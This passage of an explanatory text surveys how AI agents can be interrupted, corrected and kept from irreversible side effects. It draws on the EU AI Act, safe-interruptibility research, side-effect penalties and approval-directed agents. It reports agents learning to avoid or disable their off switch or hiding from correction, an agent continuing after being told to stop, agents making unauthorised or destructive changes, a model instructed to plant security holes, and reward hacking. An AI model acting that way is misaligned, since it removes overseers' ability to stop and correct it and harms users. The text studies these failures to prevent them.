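When an overseer stops an agent, other people are left with whatever intermediate state it has reached. In the records move, customers notice nothing if the agent stops after copying and verifying the records. But if it has already sent customers to a copy that nobody has checked, they may be using faulty records until someone intervenes, and letting the agent finish might have been better.

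### States an agent can be left in

If every step of a task leaves things in a state the overseer would approve, the overseer can stop the agent after any step. But some states are acceptable only for a limited time. For example, an agent might move customer records by copying them, verifying the copies, and deleting the originals, and then notify the customers. Until the notice goes out, customers don't know where their records are. That is fine if it goes out the same afternoon, but not if the agent is stopped for a month first.

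Let $A$ be the set of approvable states, and let $w(s,t)$ be the state that $s$ turns into if the agent does nothing for a time $t$. If a person needs a time $T$ to take over, the overseer can safely stop the agent in the states

$$H_T = \{\, s : w(s,t) \in A \text{ for every } 0 \leq t \leq T \,\}.$$

The set of safe stopping points shrinks as $T$ grows, so an agent that works overnight has fewer of them than one whose overseer is at the next desk.

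This is stricter than the safe set used earlier for the database move, which includes any state where some action is sure to keep the agent safe. Suppose an agent keeps a shop online by restarting a faulty program every hour. It can do this indefinitely, but if it stops, the shop goes down within an hour.

When the agent is outside $H_T$, it needs a stopping routine, a short series of steps that leads forwards or backwards to a state in $H_T$. For example, if it has switched off every copy of a program to install a patch, it can start the old copies again. Sometimes no routine is sure to work, as when the agent in the database move has already cancelled the old server.

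A stop also has to arrive in time. A stop button would have saved PocketOS's database only if someone had pressed it before the agent's single request was sent. A delay like Railway's leaves time to react after the request.

### What official texts ask for

The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to step in while it is running, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something equivalent so that it halts in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). High-risk systems include some hiring software and some safety components of machines. A button that only cuts the power might not meet this requirement if the agent is halfway through a task.

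The rule leaves some room for interpretation, because it applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and the article doesn't define a safe state. The article also requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, which is easy when the output is a recommendation but much harder when it is a payment or a deleted file. Many agents that book trips or write code probably don't count as high-risk, so the rule wouldn't apply to them.

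The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk obligations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The new dates are December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

In their guidance on agents, AI developers, government institutes and academics who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommend that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point. The controls should work outside the agent's own reasoning, and the agent shouldn't be able to tamper with them. Software that blocks an agent's calls doesn't need its cooperation, but typing "stop" into a chat works only if the model obeys. One Cursor user's agent kept running commands after being told to stop. The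 group also recommends milder measures, such as slowing the agent down or cutting it off from some resources.

The guidance makes whoever controls the environment where the agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. This may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. That makes sense in the PocketOS case, where Railway had the off-site copies and Crane couldn't reach them. But neither Railway nor Crane could have removed an email from a customer's inbox. Operators can reverse an agent's actions "at any point" only if the agent takes no irreversible actions, or if something holds those back.

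Stopping one agent may not be enough when it has given work to others. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that overseers need to track every process an agent has started or delegated, so they can stop those too. Otherwise, if an overseer stops an agent that is planning a trip, another agent it delegated to could still book the hotel. They also ask for a safe way to resume if the interruption turns out to be unwarranted. An agent that resumes shouldn't assume that its earlier checks still hold. Suppose it copied a customer database and verified the copy on Friday, but was stopped before it deleted the original. If customers added records over the weekend, the copy is out of date, and deleting the original would lose the new records.

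### When the user changes the request

A user may also interrupt an agent because they want something different. Even if the agent has made no mistakes, a booking the user approved an hour ago can conflict with the new request. If $A_0$ is the set of states approvable under the old request and $A_1$ the set approvable under the new one, the current state may be in $A_0$ but not in $A_1$.

Zhai and colleagues designed a method that lets the user send a revision at any time, without the agent having to pause and ask first. The software checks for revisions after each of the agent's actions, thoughts and tool results. A revision still has to wait for the current call to finish, which could take a while if the agent is copying a million records.

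They tested five kinds of revision:

- The user adds something, such as "also invite the marketing team".
- The user sets a tighter limit, such as a maximum budget of 5,000.
- The user replaces one part of the plan with another, such as an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue.
- The user drops a requirement.
- The user changes the order in which the agent should do things.

When a revision arrives after $n$ steps, the agent keeps the first $k$ steps and abandons the rest. The adaptation cost is

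$$\text{cost}(k) = C_{\text{comp}}(k+1,\ldots,n) + C_{\text{waste}}(k+1,\ldots,n).$$

The first term is the cost of undoing or compensating for the abandoned steps, and the second is the work that went into them. The formula leaves out the cost of the new plan, so it doesn't count the higher price of a hotel room the agent cancels and has to rebook.

### The earliest-conflict rule

The agent must choose $k$. Under Zhai and colleagues' rule, it finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the revised request and keeps everything before that action. If the action is step $i$, then $k = i-1$.

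Their proof makes three assumptions. The first is that the agent can keep a set of opening steps whenever all the compensable and irreversible actions among them fit the new request. The other two are that abandoning more steps never reduces the compensation or the waste. The proof then takes three lines:

1. The agent can't keep step $i$, so $k$ can be at most $i-1$.
2. Any smaller $k$ abandons the same steps and at least one more, so neither cost can be lower.
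3. Therefore $k = i-1$ has the lowest possible total cost.

Zhai and colleagues also claim that no other choice is as good, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. If neither taking nor undoing the extra abandoned step adds to the total being minimized, a smaller $k$ does equally well, so the rule is still optimal but not uniquely so.

Suppose an agent has taken six steps to organise a company dinner, and the user then asks to hold it outdoors on the same evening.

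| Step | Action | Cost to undo | Fits the new request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for venues | Nothing to undo | Yes |
| 2 | Write the guest list | Free | Yes |
| 3 | Order wine | \$20 fee | Yes |
| 4 | Book an indoor room | \$50 fee | No |
| 5 | Put the room in the shared calendar | Free | No |
| 6 | Hire a photographer | \$40 fee | Yes |

The first conflict with a cost is at step 4, so the agent keeps the first three steps. If each abandoned step also wastes \$1 of work, the choices compare as follows:

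| Steps kept | Fees | Wasted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | \$90 | \$3 | \$93 |
| 2 | \$110 | \$4 | \$114 |
| 1 | \$110 | \$5 | \$115 |
| 0 | \$110 | \$6 | \$116 |

The rule correctly picks \$93, but an ordinary event planner would cancel the room, correct the calendar and leave the photographer alone, for \$52. The proof doesn't cover this option because it only covers options that keep an unbroken run of steps from the start. Zhai and colleagues' algorithm undoes every change after the first conflict, whether or not that change conflicts with the new request. If the photographer were non-refundable, the algorithm would treat the booking as a problem even though the user still wants it.

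The order of work is also questionable. The algorithm undoes the abandoned steps from oldest to newest, the opposite of a saga's order. It also finishes undoing them before it makes a new plan, so if every outdoor venue is full, the company no longer has the indoor room either. The agent could instead reserve an outdoor venue before cancelling the room, because holding two venues for a few minutes is usually a much better intermediate state than having none.

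The algorithm also depends on a language model to decide whether each compensable or irreversible action fits the new request. If the model misses the conflict at step 4, the agent will continue with an indoor room even though the new request is for an outdoor dinner.

### How much the theory proves

Zhai and colleagues' central claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Their proposition extends the result on irreversible conflicts to the other classes: a conflicting read needs no undoing, a conflicting reversible action usually takes little effort to undo, and a conflicting compensable action always incurs some penalty. These cases also follow from the definitions, and they don't help anyone classify an action, which is the difficult part in practice.

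A corollary tries to predict how hard a task will be to revise. It defines the reversibility ratio $\rho$ as the share of a task's available tools that are read-only or reversible, and claims that among $n$ actions, the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least

$$(1-\rho)\,n.$$

This would be true if the agent used every tool equally often and every costly action conflicted with the revision, but neither is likely. Suppose an agent has one search tool and one booking tool, so $\rho = 0.5$, and makes 19 searches and one booking. The corollary implies that at least ten of these actions are costly, but only the booking is, and it adds no extra cost if the user still wants it.

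One of the paper's examples contradicts the corollary. In an event-planning run with $\rho = 0.25$, the revision arrives after nine actions. The corollary predicts that at least 6.75 of them are costly, but eight are read-only or reversible.

The ratio may still be a rough guide for choosing tools. But an agent with a single irreversible tool can do more damage than one with ten compensable tools, so designers would learn more by looking at which actions the agent is likely to take and when.

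### 1,008 simulated runs

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on three tasks: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. Each takes 12 to 15 steps with simulated tools. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, and a separate DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5. The 1,008 runs cover seven methods, with 144 runs each. These are the five main ones:

| Method | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Total steps | Tokens |
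|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Accept the revision but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

The rule produced work of about the same quality as a full restart and discarded 14.6 times fewer actions. In a slightly larger set of runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality was −0.27 to 0.05, so any loss of quality is probably small.

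The figure of 14.6 is less impressive than it sounds because the test's design largely determines it. The revision always arrives immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicts it, so the rule has to discard only about one action, while a restart discards everything. Over the whole task, the rule took only 9% fewer steps than a restart and used 17% more tokens. A user who pays by the token would have been better off starting again, unless the abandoned actions were expensive to undo.

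The benefit also depends on the kind of revision. When the user set a tighter limit, the rule scored 2.72, compared with 1.92 for undoing nothing, because earlier actions had often already broken the new limit. When the user only added something, the rule scored 3.60 and undoing nothing scored 3.63, since an addition such as an extra guest doesn't usually require the agent to cancel anything.

The rule's advantage over undoing nothing is not very stable. When Zhai and colleagues split the results by four levels of $\rho$, the rule scored higher than undoing nothing at one level, lower at another and the same at the other two. This is hard to reconcile with its clear lead in the overall average.

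With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, a full restart 2.48, and ignoring the revision 2.08. On average, following the rule was therefore no better than ignoring the user. Zhai and colleagues explain that the method needs an agent that can make a good new plan after undoing part of the old one. Newer models may do better. These results also don't show how well the rule works with live services, where a cancellation can fail or someone may already have acted on the original booking.

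### Whether transactions shut the user out

Zhai and colleagues present their method as an alternative to transactions. In a transaction, they say, an agent takes a request and doesn't speak to the user again until it has finished, so a user who spots a mistake must either wait for the wrong result or lose all the progress.

This objection applies to many agents but not to transactions in general. A database transaction controls when a group of changes becomes final, and it doesn't have to stop the user from talking to the agent before then. Atomix can abandon a transaction if it is vetoed just before the commit. Cordon holds messages in its outbox until someone approves them. In both systems, a user can object while some of the effects are still easy to discard.

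Staging would have helped in Zhai and colleagues' tests. In each of the three tasks, the first compensable action is sending a proposal, an itinerary or a draft for reviewers. If the software had held that message, the agent could have replaced it when the revision arrived, and nobody would have needed a correction. Staging wouldn't work as well if the agent needed a reply before it could continue, and it doesn't help when the agent has to reserve a hotel room early.

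Their point about lost progress is stronger. If a transaction can only commit or abort, every revision means starting again. When Atomix aborts a transaction, it cancels all of the reservations. For the company dinner, this would mean paying \$110 in fees, including those for the wine and the photographer that the user still wants.

Many databases have a partial solution called a savepoint, a mark inside a transaction that a program can return to without abandoning earlier work. An agent could set a savepoint before each step that has a cost, hold back its messages, and return to the latest savepoint that fits the new request. The overseer could then revise the task and would have some protection against early release. The agent would still have to pay for any real reservations it cancelled.

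### Agents that learn to avoid the stop button

Using a stop button during training can also teach an agent to avoid interruptions or to seek them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to prevent this in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Because of these interruptions, an attempt to fetch a box earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its designers wanted it to prefer fetching boxes. With a different task, a robot might learn to disable the button that switches it off.

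Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. Let $\pi$ be the agent's ordinary policy, its rule for choosing actions, and let $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ be the policy it must follow when interrupted. After a history $h$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

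Here $I(h)$ is the call for an interruption, such as an operator pressing the button, and $\theta_t$ limits how often the call takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, as $\theta_t$ rises to 1, its ordinary policy still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Many learning methods keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching a new state $s'$, two common methods move the estimate towards different targets:

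$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

A robot might earn rewards outdoors but sometimes be interrupted and forced to go inside. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the new state, so being forced inside doesn't lower its estimate of what the robot can earn outdoors. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even a forced one, so it learns that going outside is less worthwhile. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible if it learns from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

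The guarantee requires the agent to keep exploring, so early in training the software sometimes has to ignore the button. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$. With $c = 1$, about one press in seven would still have no effect after 1,000 steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but leaves less room for exploration. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover tasks where the agent can do permanent damage. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether all methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. Developers train many language-model agents with methods of this kind.

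Safe interruptibility also doesn't ensure that the agent stops in a good state. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. If doing the work in two different orders leads to the same final state and the same reward, it has no reason to prefer the order with better intermediate states. For example, an agent moving records might stop without resisting but have sent customers to an unchecked copy a minute earlier.

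Designers can deal with part of this by having $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ do more than freeze the agent. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that it could make a robot step away from a cliff. For an agent that repairs cloud services, it could restart the old program before halting. But someone has to write such a routine for each dangerous state, and it can't help if the agent has already done something irreversible.

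Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case in which the agent knows about an interruption in advance, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. The agent should then prepare its current tasks so that the interruption does as little harm as possible, without trying to prevent it. They say this may need a completely different solution, because the agent has to take the interruption into account when it plans, which their method trains it not to do.

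## Penalising an agent for closing off options

A safely interruptible agent still has no reason to prefer an order of work with better intermediate states. Designers can give it one by reducing its reward whenever it closes off options that someone may want later. If the training works, the agent avoids such steps even when no gate would have stopped it.

### The box in the corner

Leike, Martic and colleagues tested reinforcement learning agents on small grids of squares in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one of these grids, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box by walking into it, but can't pull it. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still push it back.

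The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, so an agent that maximises it takes the short route. An overseer who might want the box somewhere else tomorrow would approve only the longer route. Leike and colleagues kept a score hidden from the agent, deducting 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. They expected ordinary learning methods to do badly on such scores, and the two they tested did.

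A version with nine squares is small enough to check by hand:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (agent) | wall | wall |
| 3 | 4 (box) | 5 | 6 |
| wall | 7 | 8 (goal) | 9 |

The short route is 4, 5, 8. Its first move pushes the box down to square 7, where it stays permanently because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. The longer route, 1, 3, 4, 7, 8, pushes the box right to square 5. The agent can later walk round to square 6 and push the box back to square 4.

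### Relative reachability

A rule that penalises the agent when it can no longer return to the starting state can't distinguish the two routes, because the exact starting state is out of reach after either push. When the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on square 5, and the box cuts it off from squares 1, 2 and 3. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that such a rule also penalises breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

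They instead measure how much the agent has lost. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. If $\gamma_r = 1$ and nothing happens by chance, $R$ is 1 when the agent can get to $y$ at all and 0 when it can't. A smaller $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count as less reachable.

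The penalty compares the current state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$ and averages the losses over the set $S$ of all states:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\bigl(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\bigr).$$

At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus $\beta d$, where the designers choose the weight $\beta$.

In the nine-square world, a state consists of the positions of the agent and the box, so there are $9 \times 8 = 72$ states. The table shows how many of them the agent can reach, with $\gamma_r = 1$ and the goal treated as an ordinary square.

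| Position of the box | Before the push | After pushing it to 7 | After pushing it to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4, with the agent on 1, 2 or 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, with the agent on 5 to 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **48** | **8** | **37** |

If the baseline is the state just before the push, the short route has a penalty of $40/72 \approx 0.56$ and the longer route $11/72 \approx 0.15$. The longer route takes two more moves, so the agent prefers it if

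$$\beta \times \frac{40-11}{72} > 2,$$

which means a $\beta$ above about 5.

The penalty discourages the agent from pushing the box into the corner but doesn't forbid it. With $\beta = 10$, the agent will make a detour of up to four extra moves to protect the box, but will corner it if the detour is any longer. Krakovna and colleagues deliberately chose a penalty over a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, so an agent under a strict ban would never make one, however much its user wanted it.

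### Choosing the baseline

The result also depends on which state the designers compare the current one with. The simplest choice is the starting state, but the agent is then also penalised for options that other people close off. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised in this way takes the dish off the belt. An agent moving customer records might similarly stop customers from deleting their accounts.

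Designers can instead compare the current state with a world in which the agent never acted. The person then eats the sushi in both worlds, and the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the belt and break. In the comparison world the vase is broken, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. It therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back so that it breaks.

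*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both faults by comparing the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent then receives the penalty for each action once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing its work.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. To detect the effect, the software has to simulate what follows if the agent places the vase and what follows if it doesn't, with the agent doing nothing more in either case, and find that the vase breaks only in the first.

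Doing nothing can also be a bad default. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car closes off no options, so the agent isn't penalised for it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but they don't know how to define one for every task. For an agent halfway through installing a patch, a tested stopping routine might be a good default.

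### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues assume that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it after watching the agent. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. The designers don't yet know what the correct reward is, but broken equipment gets in the way of almost any goal that involves the factory. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one.

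Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_N$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most future reward that the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. The agent then learns from the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

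The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this penalty, with one auxiliary reward for each state.

The main difference is that attainable utility preservation takes the absolute value of the change in what the agent can do, so it penalises gains as well as losses. Relative reachability penalises only losses. Suppose a person is about to switch the agent off. If the agent hides, the overseer can no longer correct it. A penalty on losses doesn't discourage this, because by hiding the agent can do more than it could have done after being switched off. Penalising gains fixes this, though Krakovna and colleagues note that it can also discourage changes people want.

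A penalty that is too large stops the agent from finishing. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, after which the agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary reward. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so finishing earns $1-\lambda$ after the penalty, and an agent with $\lambda > 1$ never goes to the goal.

They tested the method in five small worlds with 30 random auxiliary rewards:

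| What the agent should do | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the box out of the corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Leave its off switch working | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescue a vase and not put it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Leave a passing pallet alone | Passed | Passed | Passed |

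The table exaggerates the difference between the two penalties. The version of relative reachability in these tests used the never-acted baseline, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass every test if it used their baseline and the absolute value. The agent in the last column also had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the off switch, because its penalty didn't capture the delayed effect of doing so. More surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour.

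In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, much depended on the weight $\beta$. They tried values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average hidden score. A designer who could calculate such a score for a real task would already know which side effects matter, and could penalise those directly.

### Asking a person which states are traps

Both penalties assume that the agent can work out what it can still reach. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) lets a learning agent ask a person instead. In one task, a simulated robot arm practises moving a mug to a chosen place. If it knocks the mug out of reach, it can't continue until someone puts the mug back. "Irreversible" here means only that the agent can't recover by itself.

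The PAINT method trains a neural network to predict whether the agent can still recover. When the predicted probability of recovery falls below 0.5, the agent asks a person for help. The person resets the world and labels some of the states since the last reset as reversible or irreversible.

The person needs to label only a few states, because once an agent enters an irreversible state, every later state in that run is also irreversible. The software asks the person about the middle state of the run, then about the middle of whichever half contains the change from reversible to irreversible, and continues until it finds the first irreversible state. For a run of 1,000 states, this takes about 10 questions. The agent then learns to avoid irreversible states, because each one earns slightly less than the lowest reward in the task.

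In a maze with trenches, the person gave about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. In the mug task and a peg-insertion task, the agent asked for 80 and 124 resets respectively, about one for every 25,000 steps. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that thousands of labels is still a lot. They also warn that if the agent first meets a kind of trap late in training, the network may not recognise it and the agent may be slow to ask for help.

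The agent has to fall into traps to learn about them. In the maze, it acted at random after deciding it was stuck, because this gave the network more examples and sped up learning. That is harmless in a simulation, but an agent that manages a company's database would have to learn on a copy.

Grinsztajn and colleagues' Reversibility-Aware Exploration (2021) needs no labels, because it learns from the order of events. If the agent often sees whole vases break but never sees a broken one become whole, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the agent needed many more resets with this method than with PAINT. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the method learns only from what the agent has tried, so it may wrongly classify a state as impossible to return to if the agent rarely does so. The paper adds a rollback after a bad move, which requires an environment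 that software can rewind.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Language-model agents still cause side effects that a score for the final result would miss. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 leading models carried out 201 office tasks and made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and warns that it may reassure users so that they don't look for the damage.

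Attainable utility preservation is hard to apply to such agents directly. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give three reasons: someone has to calculate what the agent could achieve under each auxiliary reward, there is no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and the method doesn't guarantee any particular rate of harm. They keep the form of the penalty but replace the auxiliary rewards with reviewers, such as smaller language models. If reviewer $i$ gives action $a$ the score $q_i(s,a)$, and $a_0$ is a cautious default such as doing nothing, the penalty is

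$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

The software picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own rating. It then observes the harm $\ell_t$, between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm is at most $\alpha$. The proof assumes that the default is always harmless and that at least one reviewer scores every other action differently from the default.

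The test used 300 programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security hole in the most thorough patch. Ten reviewers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
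| Always the least thorough | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method comes close to its targets, but the benefit is modest. Compared with always choosing the least thorough patch, the method with a 5% target solved about seven more problems but let through 15 patches with security holes, a trade few companies would want. The results were better in a text adventure game with ethical choices, where a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward.

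A limit on the average rate of harm also doesn't ensure that every state is acceptable, and Overman and Bayati don't recommend the method by itself for rare catastrophes. Another problem is that the absolute value penalises even actions that every reviewer considers safer than the default.

Another possibility is to teach the model directly. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small language models in a simulated office where each tool has a label such as "read", "write" or "destructive". Before taking a destructive action, the model is supposed to propose it and wait for the user to confirm. Before training, a model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in the main test. After training on good examples, it completed 99% of the tasks in that test, up from 53%.

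But the habit of asking first carried over only partly to the unfamiliar tools of an online shop, because the model had learned to associate it with the names of familiar tools. Showing the model the labels helped only a little. Kovalenko and Redchych also tried training the model away from specific mistakes, but this added nothing to training on good examples. The result is evidence against relying on penalties to train such models, though it comes from small models and one simulated world.

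### Open options and approval

An overseer may want an agent to close off an option, or may object to a step that closes off none. The penalties also depend on knowing which states are reachable, and this is hard to work out outside a small grid. The nine-square world has 72 states, giving 5,184 pairs to compare. An office described by 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million states and about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues concede that the exact calculation isn't practical beyond simple worlds like the grid, and suggest using a sample of representative states. Attainable utility preservation avoids comparing all the pairs, but the agent still has to learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal.

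*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses agents' logs to bound the probability that an agent triggers an irreversible action before its task ends. Logs are a practical source of data, but they contain little about actions that no agent has tried. The PocketOS agent's deletion request was such an action until the agent sent it.

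Even with a perfect model, the agent can do reversible things that its overseer would forbid. It might open a colleague's private file, or move money to another account for an hour and return it. With $\gamma_r = 1$, relative reachability does not penalise a change that the agent can fully undo. *POLAR* has the same limit, and states that its score measures whether an action is recoverable, not whether the user authorised it.

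Setting $\gamma_r$ below 1 helps somewhat, because the agent is then penalised for changes that take time to undo. A model that included what people know would also count a leak as irreversible. Neither change helps with an agent that reads a private file and tells nobody. For such cases, Krakovna and colleagues' best reply is that designers can combine the penalty with human oversight. The penalty would then prevent many accidents that nobody thought to mention, and people would have fewer rules to teach the agent.

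The penalty also counts losses that nobody minds. Of the 11 states that the agent loses on the longer route, eight have the box in the corner, so the agent is penalised for losing the ability to get the box stuck there. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting states by importance. If the corner states have a weight of zero, the penalty for the longer route falls from 11/72 to 3/72, while the penalty for the short route stays at 40/72. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest auxiliary rewards related to the agent's work, such as handling vases or keeping the floor clean.

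These replies are sensible, but they lose some of the original appeal, which was that the agent could be careful without knowing what its overseer wanted. The weights must be set, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning them from human feedback.

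## Training an agent on approval of each step

Designers who need human feedback to set a penalty's weights could use that feedback more directly by training the agent to take the steps its overseer would approve. In the records move, such an agent would verify the copy before deleting the original because its overseer would rate that step higher. Nobody would have to calculate which options the deletion would rule out.

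### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this kind of agent in *Approval directed agents* (2014). For each action it could take, the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give after considering the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A later post of his, *Abstract approval-direction*, writes this rating as $V(a)$. If $U$ is a score for outcomes, the two kinds of agent choose an action $a$ as follows:

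$$\text{goal-directed: } \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(\text{outcome of } a)\bigr] \qquad\quad \text{approval-directed: } \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(a)\bigr].$$

"At length" means roughly a few hours. Christiano worries that an overseer who reflected for much longer might come to care about different things. The rating he describes is therefore close to the test for an approvable state, which also keeps the overseer's values fixed.

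Christiano favors approval-directed agents partly because rating an action is easier than scoring an outcome. To score everything a powerful agent might bring about, someone would have to judge the whole future. He also argues that an agent with the wrong goal may never correct it and may hide the problem, while an approval-directed agent leaves each decision to the overseer's judgment when the situation arises.

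He also expects mistakes to do less damage, because an overseer who rates actions carelessly will get careless work from the agent, notice the problem and fix it. This is a good argument for reversible actions, but an overseer who carelessly approves deleting the only copy of a database can't recover it by noticing the mistake later.

One objection is that such an agent can do no better than its overseer's foresight. When it plays chess, it makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano accepts that the weaker of the agent and the overseer limits the quality of the decisions. He proposes improving them together. A person starts by overseeing a simple agent, then uses that agent's help to oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. This could work if the overseer at each stage can recognise the next agent's mistakes, but that assumption may fail.

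The overseer's ratings also have to allow for the agent's uncertainty. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives a needless detour 0.995, because it wastes only a little time, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.995 and the agent takes it. An agent that might do something irreversible needs ratings that reflect how bad each mistake would be.

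### Two training objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to take a step that earns little now because it leads to larger rewards later. If the rewards don't quite match what the designers want, the agent may learn to exploit the difference, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is harder to detect when it takes several steps, because an early step can undermine the checks on a later one.

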